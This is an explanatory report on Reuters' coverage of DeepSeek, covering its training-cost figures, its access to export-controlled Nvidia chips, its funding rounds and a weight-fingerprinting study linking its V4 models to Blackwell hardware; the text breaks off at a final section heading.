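# Reuters' reporting on DeepSeek and China's leading AI labs

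## What is DeepSeek, and what has Reuters reported about it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, started it in 2023. The company publishes the weights of its main models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can download and run them. Few people outside the industry had heard of it before January 2025, when its model R1 set off a worldwide fall in share prices. Since then, the news agency Reuters has published a series of stories about DeepSeek's founder, chips, plans and dealings with the Chinese and US governments. DeepSeek rarely answers reporters, so these stories matter more than they would if it answered more often.

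### High-Flyer and the shock of January 2025

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models rather than human judgement. Liang co-founded the fund in 2015, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025). Reuters' February investigation, *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), reports that High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $165 million) on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, the second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer also funded DeepSeek's research from its own research budget, The Edge Singapore reported. DeepSeek therefore began with a large stock of hardware and no need for outside investors. Liang was still hesitant to take their money in March 2025, Nover wrote in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment — for now*, but in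 October 2026 Reuters reported that the company was close to raising about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion).

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made it. Researchers took an existing language model, V3-Base, gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarded it for correct answers without showing it worked solutions. The first result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Further rounds of training fixed most of this and produced R1.

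Within a week DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT at the top of the download charts. Yam and Ha (2025) reported for Radio Free Asia, in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, that world stock markets lost about $1 trillion on Monday 27 January. AI shares had risen in large part because investors expected better models to need ever more chips, and R1 looked like a counterexample. Fortune (2025) described a circulating claim that DeepSeek had built its latest model in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's next model.

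### Where the cost figures come from

The "under $6 million" is not a figure for R1 at all. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published a month earlier about V3, its general-purpose model. The researchers count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one Nvidia H800 chip running for an hour, and multiply by an assumed rental price of $2:

- Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text: 2,664,000 hours
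- Context extension, which lets it handle longer documents: 119,000 hours
- Post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant: 5,000 hours
- Total: 2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek says training took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2,664,000 GPU hours. Spread over the company's 2,048 H800s, that takes about 54 days, consistent with the "two months" in press reports.

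The total covers one successful training run. The researchers state that it excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips, though the researchers do not list these as omissions. The two High-Flyer clusters cost about thirty times the V3 figure, and a rival fund manager told Reuters that senior data scientists at High-Flyer often earn 1.5 million yuan (around $200,000) a year.

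Some experts at the time called the figure exaggerated or false, but they appear to have been wrong about the chip-hours, at least. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it needs little computation to train for its size. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own scaling formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. DeepSeek still used far fewer chip-hours than Meta, whose Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, eleven times as many, for comparable or worse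 performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). These checks cover only the one training run and don't show how many failed or exploratory runs came before it.

In September 2025 Reuters put a much smaller number in a headline: $294,000 to train R1. The source was a new, longer version of DeepSeek's own R1 paper, and *DeepSeek-R1* sets out the arithmetic:

- R1-Zero: 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours
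- Creating training examples: 5,000 chip-hours
- R1 itself: 512 H800s for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours
- Total: 147,000 hours × $2 = $294,000

The $294,000 covers a training stage that DeepSeek added to its existing V3-Base model. Training V3-Base and then adding this stage would cost nearly $5.9 million at the same rental price, again without the failed experiments, the hardware or the staff. The $294,000 also leaves out preparatory trials that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a smaller model. The headline was accurate but incomplete, and a reader who remembered "under $6 million" as the cost of R1 could easily have concluded that DeepSeek had cut its estimate by 95%.

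Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein told clients in February 2025 that DeepSeek charged users 20 to 40 times less than OpenAI did for equivalent models. But Adnan Masood of the technology company UST told Reuters that DeepSeek's R1 often used three times as many tokens to reason as OpenAI's scaled-down model, so the saving per answer was smaller than the difference in listed prices.

Distillation may be another gap in the accounts. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek openly does this with its own models. It fine-tuned six small models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, giving them much of R1's reasoning ability at little cost. Fortune reported that OpenAI began investigating in January 2025 whether DeepSeek had done the same with OpenAI's model. The investigation alone doesn't establish that it had, but if so, part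 of V3's or R1's ability would rest on computing that OpenAI paid for, which a count of DeepSeek's chip-hours would not include.

### Which Nvidia chips China could buy

Both papers name chips that Nvidia could once lawfully sell to China, and the dates when those sales were legal matter for almost everything Reuters has written about DeepSeek since. US export controls require a licence to send certain chips to certain countries or buyers. For most of the period, the US government reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was in effect a ban.

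| Chip | What it is | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Flagship of the generation before Hopper | Yes, until August 2022 |
| H100 | Hopper flagship | No; the August 2022 controls came before it reached the market |
| H800 | H100 with slower links between chips, made for China | Yes, from its launch after the 2022 controls until October 2023 |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | Not until January 2026; then under licence; Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping |
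| Blackwell (B200, GB200) | The generation after Hopper | No |

The first US export rule covered chips that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia sold China versions below that limit, including the H800 (Fortune, 2023). The government closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia had expected a month's grace period but disclosed on 24 October that the new rules applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100 and H800 (Fortune, 2023). The controls restrict new exports but do not require Chinese companies to give up chips they already have. High-Flyer's A100 cluster was running before the first ban, and DeepSeek could lawfully have bought H800s for much of 2023. Whether it also obtained chips that were never legal to sell in China is disputed.

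Nvidia next offered China the H20, a weaker Hopper chip. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government had informed it on 9 April 2025 that the H20 also needed a licence. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could have the H200, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and it caps shipments of a product to China at half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. The B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds the rule's limits on both processing power and memory speed, although the rule does not mention Blackwell by name.

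Nvidia's H200 exports to China stayed low for months. Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that they had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales of licensed Hopper products then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before stopping. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, meant to reduce dependence on American technology, are at least partly responsible. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that Washington moved in the same week to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad.

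### How a news agency works

Reuters syndicates its stories, selling them to newspapers, broadcasters and websites that run them whole, cut them or rewrite them, so one report can look like many. The November 2026 story about Nvidia appeared in Pakistan's *Express Tribune* and in Singapore as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The two texts are nearly identical, except that the Singapore version converts the dollars into local currency and the Pakistani one adds links to its own coverage. An American radio station, 93.3 The Drive, carried Reuters' *Exclusive-China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026), and on the same day Cooper (2026) wrote it up for the technology site Engadget with credit to Reuters. None of these versions corroborates Reuters' reporting, because any error by the agency's three sources would be repeated in all of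 them.

"Exclusive" in a headline means that Reuters says it is the first to report the central fact. The label doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. The words at the end of the headline, such as "sources say" or "official says", are more useful for judging that because they show whose claim it is.

Most of the exclusives on DeepSeek depend on sources the reporters know but do not name. The usual label is "people familiar with the matter", which could cover an employee, an investor, a supplier or a civil servant. The sourcing varies within the February 2025 investigation. Three people familiar with the company said DeepSeek was hurrying out R2, the successor to R1, but only two of them gave the original launch date. The reporters interviewed a dozen former employees, along with people in the fund industry, for the history of the company, and one former researcher, Benjamin Liu, spoke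 under his own name. The report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval came from a single person "familiar with Chinese official thinking". That claim is plausible, but it has much less support than the account of office life.

Reporters also ask the people concerned to respond to their claims before publishing. Reuters often reports that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, which is routine for the company and neither confirms nor denies the claims. The phrase "Reuters could not verify" is a stronger warning. It means the agency is confident that a source made the claim but has not been able to confirm independently that it is true.

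### The main stories

The most serious allegations in the list below, those of June 2025 and February 2026, come from unnamed US officials, whose government has an interest in how the public sees DeepSeek. The stories about the company's plans mostly come from people familiar with those plans.

- January 2025 (public statements): a Reuters profile of Liang after R1's success.
- February 2025 (former staff, people familiar): Reuters on DeepSeek's origins, its chips and its hurry to release R2.
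- June 2025 (US official): DeepSeek is helping China's military and has tried to get round export controls.
- September 2025 (public document): DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000.
- February 2026 (US official): DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips.
- July 2026 (people familiar): DeepSeek is developing its own AI chip, from three people who spoke to Reuters.
- October 2026 (people familiar): DeepSeek is close to raising about 100 billion yuan, with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among the largest investors, as the Thai site RYT9 (2026) relayed.
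- Early November 2026 (people familiar): about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 each.
- 18 November 2026 (public statement): Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, from Kress's call with investors.

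## What did Reuters learn about Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek's plans?

Reuters' February 2025 investigation opened by reporting that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May and now wanted to release it sooner. No model called R2 ever appeared. The rest of the reporting, which covered how Liang runs the company and its relationship with Beijing, has held up much better.

### Liang's background and management

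Reuters had already profiled Liang in January, but with much less material. DeepSeek did not respond to an interview request, so Reuters relied on pictures from state television and two interviews that Liang gave to the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and July 2024. The profile is therefore largely Liang's own account of himself. For the February story, Reuters interviewed former employees and people in the fund industry, and read research papers, company posts and state media articles going back to 2019. Liang didn't answer Reuters' questions for that story either.

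Liang was born in 1985 and comes from a village in the southern province of Guangdong. He entered Zhejiang University at 17 and completed a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010, according to the January profile, which Pakistan's Business Recorder carried in full. In one of his first jobs, he ran a research department at an imaging company in Shanghai. His boss there, Zhou Chaoen, told state media that Liang hired prize-winning algorithm engineers and had a "flat management style". Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, held more than 100 billion yuan by the end of 2021. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would also pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. DeepSeek was founded a month later.

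The quotations in the January profile are mostly faithful, judging by *Deepseek*, the newsletter ChinaTalk's translation of the July 2024 interview, but one is doubtful. Reuters quotes Liang as saying that a company that makes its models open "will have soft power", a phrase most readers associate with the influence of states. ChinaTalk translates this as "cultural attraction", and the line comes just after a remark about how much technical staff enjoy seeing others build on their work. Liang seems to have been talking at least partly about recruitment.

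The February story also describes what Liang is like to work for. Chinese technology giants are known for rigid hierarchies and "996" schedules, 9 am to 9 pm six days a week. Two former DeepSeek employees described eight-hour days and a founder who went into technical details alongside interns and recent graduates. Three people familiar with pay said that both DeepSeek and High-Flyer were generous. A rival fund manager put a senior data scientist's pay at High-Flyer at 1.5 million yuan and said that competitors rarely pay more than 800,000. Both figures are for hedge funds, and Reuters gave no salary for DeepSeek.

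The dozen former employees are not a random sample, and people who agree to discuss a suddenly famous ex-employer may well be fond of it. But later evidence supports their account. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* goes through minutes, leaked in July 2026, of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. In them, Liang said that researchers rarely work overtime and that management tries to keep mandatory tasks to half of their working time, leaving the rest for projects they choose themselves. Liang had a reason to make the company sound good, but it would be odd to tell investors that staff work short hours if it weren't true.

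### DeepSeek and Beijing

On 20 January 2025 Liang was one of nine speakers at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the government's draft work report. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published a picture. Reuters reported that Liang represented the AI sector instead of the heads of better-known companies. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the symposium, a week before share prices fell on Wall Street, so officials must have chosen him for DeepSeek's earlier work.

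A person with direct knowledge of officials' thinking told Reuters that securities regulators had wanted to know years earlier why High-Flyer, a hedge fund, needed so many chips, and then decided not to intervene. After R1, at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies announced that they were using DeepSeek's models. ChinaTalk later called much of this adoption a fad, although some business customers stayed.

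The claim that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval is harder to check. Reuters' only source for it said the authorities feared that too much hype would draw unnecessary attention. China's cabinet, commerce ministry and securities regulator did not respond. Liang's silence since then fits the claim but is weak evidence for it, because he had given only two interviews before, the last half a year before R1. In its April 2026 notice for the V4 preview, DeepSeek (2026) asked the public to rely only on its official accounts for news, but a private company might do that even without orders.

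### The two techniques behind the low costs

Two former employees attributed DeepSeek's success to cheaper model designs, and Reuters explained two of these in a sentence each. Its explanation of mixture-of-experts is roughly right, but its explanation of multi-head latent attention misses the technique's main purpose.

A mixture-of-experts model processes text token by token through a stack of layers, most of which contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts in a layer and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts in each such layer, and every token also uses one additional expert. The next token may go to a different eight. Reuters wrote that such a model is divided into areas of expertise and activates only those related to a query, but the router chooses experts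 for each token, not once per query. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects, and what they learn during training need not match a human category such as law or chemistry.

This is how V3 can use only about 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. This reduces computation, but all the parameters still have to sit in memory because the model might use any of them for the next token. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses an even smaller share. DeepSeek gives it 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active.

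Reuters says multi-head latent attention (MLA) lets a model process different aspects of one piece of information simultaneously. That description also fits ordinary multi-head attention, which language models have used since 2017. The word "latent" refers to what MLA adds. To produce the next token, a model uses information from all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating everything each time, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token: a "key", used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. This store grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of a chip's memory.

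With MLA, the model keeps one much shorter set of numbers per token and works out the keys and values from it. DeepSeek introduced MLA in its V2 paper of May 2024 and described this compression as the technique's purpose. According to ChinaTalk's translation of the Waves interview, MLA needs 5% to 13% of the usual amount of memory. One chip can therefore serve more users at once or handle longer documents, which helps explain DeepSeek's low prices. A reader of the Reuters version would instead conclude that MLA mainly helps the model notice "key details".

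### What happened to R2

The two people who gave Reuters the early May date supplied no new one, only "as early as possible". The company hoped that R2 would write better code and reason in languages other than English. DeepSeek's own dated list of releases shows what came out instead:

- 25 March 2025: V3-0324, an update of V3
- 28 May 2025: R1-0528, an update of R1
- 21 August 2025: V3.1, with a further update on 22 September
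- 29 September 2025: V3.2-Exp, an experimental version
- 1 December 2025: V3.2
- 24 April 2026: a preview of V4, in Pro and Flash versions

The list runs to 13 November 2026 and includes no R2. The closest release was R1-0528, which came out about three weeks after R2's planned date, but DeepSeek evidently didn't think it deserved a new number. Some of the work meant for R2 may have gone into that update or the later V models. Both V4 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so DeepSeek no longer needs a separate R series.

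Other outlets supplied two reasons for the delay. In June 2025 Sophia (2025), in *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips*, relayed for Reuters a report by the technology site The Information. Two people had told the site that Liang was not satisfied with R2's performance and that engineers were still refining it until he approved. In August SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek had struggled to complete a successful training run for R2 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, even with Huawei's engineers on site. SiliconANGLE credits this to Reuters' sources but also quotes an expert who spoke to the Financial Times, so the Financial Times probably reported it first and Reuters passed it on. The two explanations are compatible, since a troubled training run could easily produce a model that Liang found unsatisfactory.

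The next forecast was somewhat more accurate. On 23 February 2026 a US official told Reuters about the chips used for DeepSeek's forthcoming model, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) described that model as "set to be released as soon as next week". It isn't clear whether the timing also came from the official. On 10 April the model was still "nowhere in sight", according to a story by the news agency AFP that TechCentral.ie ran as *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026). One analyst suggested to AFP that adapting the model to Chinese chips had slowed the work, and another blamed the lack of the best Nvidia hardware, but neither claimed inside knowledge. The V4 preview came out more than seven weeks after the start of the week Reuters had mentioned.

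DeepSeek then missed its own release date for V4. On 29 June it said the official release would come in mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reported that the Flash version reached public beta at the end of July. The Pro version came out on 13 August, about four weeks late, when DeepSeek was trying to regain ground from Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

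Reuters' February story was good evidence that DeepSeek was working hard on a successor to R1, but poor evidence of when the model would be released. Its sources could still have been right about the plan. The Information's report suggests that R2 was a real project on which engineers spent months, though it doesn't independently confirm the May date, which Sophia took from Reuters' earlier story. But an employee can know the target date without knowing whether the training run will work or whether Liang will like the result. A model is also much more likely to be six months late than six months early, so a planned date is closer to the earliest possible date than to the most likely one. If DeepSeek could not predict its own release two weeks ahead, two people familiar with the company had little chance of predicting it ten weeks ahead.

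### Funding and a chip of its own

Reuters ended the February investigation with Liang's remark that funding had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. The remark was already seven months old. Waves had asked about financing, and Liang answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, that there were no plans "in the short term". Two years later DeepSeek was raising money on a very large scale:

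- Early June 2026: Reuters reported from unnamed insiders that DeepSeek would raise about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first funding round, from investors including Tencent and CATL. The deal would value the company at 350 to 400 billion yuan, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek set to raise $7 BN in funding* (2026).
- 15 June: The Information reported, from two people with direct knowledge, that the round had closed at more than 50 billion yuan.
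- 25 July: Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second round, partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks to the first investors had leaked.
- 22 October: Reuters reported, from two people, that DeepSeek was finalising the round of about 100 billion yuan.

The June figures and the investors' names came from Reuters' own reporting, and the round closed within two weeks at about the size Reuters gave. For October, China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) distinguishes Reuters' reporting from Bloomberg's. Bloomberg had already reported the 100 billion yuan figure and that DeepSeek had raised its target at least twice, from 50 billion to 80 billion and then to 100 billion. Reuters' two sources supported the figure and expected the deal to close within days, but warned that the terms could still change.

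That warning was sensible, because in July would-be investors had also expected to sign within days when DeepSeek told them to wait. Deals are probably easier to forecast than models, since the parties have usually agreed on most of the terms by the time a reporter hears about a deal, though the founder can still change his mind.

If the October round closes at the reported size, the two rounds will total about 150 billion yuan, or 125 times what High-Flyer spent on its two computing clusters. High-Flyer could pay for the models DeepSeek was building in 2024, so it would be unfair to conclude that Liang was wrong then. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cites a Shanghai Securities News report that the new money is for training, computing infrastructure and hiring. DeepSeek's revenue would not cover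 these expenses. The Information reported in September that sales were running at $1 billion a year, a figure Liang had given investors, but that is a projection from recent months. The Information also put revenue at only $70 million as of July.

Money and chips are related problems. In the same 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model design and training were weaker, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again, to four times as much. A company in that position, with restricted access to the most efficient chips, has to spend more to get the same result.

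DeepSeek could spend the money on hardware. The DeepSeek chip that three people described to Reuters in July 2026 is for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. It would not replace the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek needs to train new models. It could still be valuable, because DeepSeek earns most of its revenue by charging businesses and developers to use its models, and every answer takes computing power. Inference is also easier than training for a Chinese chip to handle. According to SiliconANGLE, Huawei's engineers had more success running R2 on their chips than training it. As with R2, the three people's accounts can establish that the project exists, but DeepSeek still has to finish the design and find a factory able to make the chip. US export controls also restrict its access to such factories.

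## Did DeepSeek use Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China?

DeepSeek very probably used Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China for its V4 models. The published weights of both models contain a numerical pattern typical of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supports what a US official told Reuters two months before V4 came out. But nobody has publicly shown where those chips were, which mostly determines whether using them was legal. The case is much weaker for V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous.

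### The A100s and the H100 dispute

The oldest chips, High-Flyer's cluster of about 10,000 A100s, are not in dispute and predate the 2022 ban. Two former employees told Reuters that the cluster helped High-Flyer and DeepSeek recruit some of China's best researchers, because few other companies had one.

The H100 is more contentious because Nvidia could never lawfully sell it to China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Wang did not reply when Reuters asked him for proof, and DeepSeek did not respond to the claim.

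The chip-hours reported for V3 don't suggest that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. The reported total is about two months' work for 2,048 H800s, and 50,000 chips could in principle have done it in under two and a half days. DeepSeek could have used more chips for experiments or for serving users, but Wang offered no evidence that it had them.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had links to China's military and access to "large volumes" of H100s. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. The two descriptions are compatible, and both could mean anything from a few hundred chips to many thousands.

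Nvidia told Reuters that its own review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. This doesn't necessarily contradict the three sources, who said that DeepSeek had H100s but not that it had trained V3 or R1 on them. Nvidia also had an obvious interest in the answer. DeepSeek probably owned some H100s, because the three sources confirmed this embarrassing claim but played down the most dramatic version of the story, which people out to damage the company would have had little reason to do.

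The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran the June story under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, though the text describes only an alleged attempt to evade them. The official said that DeepSeek "sought" to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, but declined to say whether it had succeeded or to give details of the companies. The official also said that DeepSeek was trying to get remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Reuters explained further down that such access was generally legal.

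The story mentions one court case, in which Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025. Local media linked the case to shipments of Nvidia chips from Singapore to DeepSeek.

### The Blackwell exclusive

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and that the model had probably relied on distillation from American models, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

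The official would not say how the government knew any of this or how DeepSeek obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised "expansive use of export controls" but did not confirm or deny, in the statement quoted, that DeepSeek had Blackwells.

The Information reported the central allegation before Reuters, whose story credits it. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied at the time that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond.

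Reuters was first to report a US official's statement that the government believed DeepSeek had used the barred chips. Reuters called this "confirmation", which is too strong a word for a statement from one unnamed person who gave no evidence. The government may have had its own intelligence, but it may also have relied on some of the same people as The Information, in which case Reuters' report would add little independent evidence.

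The official also made two predictions that were easier to check: DeepSeek would remove the technical signs that might reveal its use of American chips, and it would say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei chips.

### Huawei and the launch of V4

Two other people told Reuters the same month that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4. The Standard in Hong Kong carried the story. AI developers usually share a major model with Nvidia and AMD before release so that the chipmakers' engineers can make it run efficiently on their chips. DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's engineers in the past, but this time it gave the Chinese companies a head start of several weeks and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

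Early access helps a chipmaker run a finished model well, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips. DeepSeek could have trained V4 entirely on Nvidia chips and still wanted it to work on Huawei's, since many of its Chinese customers can't buy anything better.

When the V4 preview came out in April, Huawei claimed that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. DeepSeek did not name all the hardware it had trained on, though it had given both the type and number of chips for V3. The official's prediction about Huawei was therefore roughly right, although the evidence is Huawei's own claim, which covered only part of one model's training. That claim does not rule out that DeepSeek used Blackwells for the rest of V4-Flash's training or for the larger model.

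### How a chip leaves traces in a model

The prediction that DeepSeek would remove the signs of American chips proved less accurate. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the small nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published its study *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The study uses only the model weights that the companies put online, not leaks or insiders.

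Before training begins, developers normally give every weight in a model a random starting value. A computer generates these values with a formula that starts from a single number, called the seed. The values are not truly random, because the same seed always gives the same results.

A modern AI chip splits the job of filling in billions of starting values among several hundred thousand threads, which run in parallel. The seed determines a separate list of numbers for each thread, and the threads take turns placing their numbers. With only three threads, A, B and C, the first six values would be A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2. With four threads, they would be A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2. The seed and the lists are the same, but the order changes from the fourth position on.

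The number of threads depends on the chip. For a large job, the widely used software PyTorch runs 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, as Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. Different generations of Nvidia chip have different numbers of cores, so they arrange the starting values differently:

| Chips | Cores | Threads | Matching DeepSeek model |
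|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

Training then changes some weights more than others. Weights for words or symbols that never appeared in the training data stay almost exactly at their starting values, while the rest keep a weak statistical relationship to theirs.

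DePue didn't know the seeds, so the study had to search for the seed and the thread layout together. It tried about six trillion combinations, calculated the starting values each would have produced, and compared them with the published weights. It then tested the best combination on weights kept out of the search.

With six trillion attempts, some will match fairly well by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, or eight standard deviations above the typical result for unrelated numbers. Six models matched Blackwell, including two of DeepSeek's, and the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

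The study also provides good evidence against a stronger objection, that the method has a systematic error. DePue applied it to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched their disclosures every time. The method also doesn't label every recent Chinese model as Blackwell, since the newest models the study could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies matched Hopper.

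DePue also tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. The Russian article *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that, for V4-Flash, a B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights almost perfectly, 445 of them to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them.

One other chip, AMD's MI300X, could have left the same pattern, because it can be set up to use 148 or 152 of its cores. It also needs a licence for China. But AMD and Nvidia chips round one calculation slightly differently. Of the 377 values where this changes the result, V4-Flash matched Nvidia on 363 and AMD on none. The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, and the study reports no run on physical chips for that model. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster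 in an odd way for no clear benefit.

The result for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's account but doesn't settle the dispute about H100s. The H800, the H100 SXM and the H200 all have 132 active cores, so the method can't be used to distinguish a lawful H800 from a smuggled H100.

DePue put the code and samples of the weights online so that others could repeat parts of the work. Antipov wrote four days after publication that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. The conclusions about V4-Flash are the best supported because they rest on the search, the physical test and the exclusion of AMD.

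### Did the Blackwells also do the training?

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created a model's starting weights, a brief step at the very beginning. A company could create the weights on one machine and then move them to a different cluster for training. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* (2026), for example, made the allegation about training in its headline. DePue's own summary is more careful and describes the fingerprint as support for the inference that the same kind of chip trained the model, not proof of it.

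It's hard to see why DeepSeek would have created the starting weights on one generation of chip and trained the model on another, though. Creating the weights is normally the first step of the training job and runs on the same machines. The 24 known cases also suggest that developers don't often switch. If they did, the fingerprint should sometimes have failed to match the hardware they disclosed, but it matched every time.

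A model can still be trained on several kinds of chip. Kimi K2.7-Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is built on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches a B200 or B300. Huawei's claim about V4-Flash could also be true if DeepSeek did most of the training on Blackwells and a later stage on Huawei chips. The fingerprint cannot show how DeepSeek divided the training between them.

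Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells to train V4-Pro and 1,000 to 1,500 to train V4-Flash if it used no other chips. It based the estimates on each model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The uncertainty is large, and the full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000. But the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek actually used 2,048. At the study's price of roughly $70,000 per chip, the V4-Pro cluster would cost about $140 million to $175 million, close to what High-Flyer spent on its two clusters. The estimate also fits The Information's report of "thousands" of chips, although it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek got them.

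Together, these findings are good evidence for the central claim in Reuters' February story. Before anyone outside DeepSeek could examine V4's weights, the official said the company had used Blackwells, and both V4 models turned out to be consistent with that. It would have been a risky guess, since many Chinese companies still seem to have been using Hopper chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove the evidence, but the company apparently left at least some of it. DeepSeek may not have known that this kind of evidence existed.

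### Where were the chips, and did anyone break the law?

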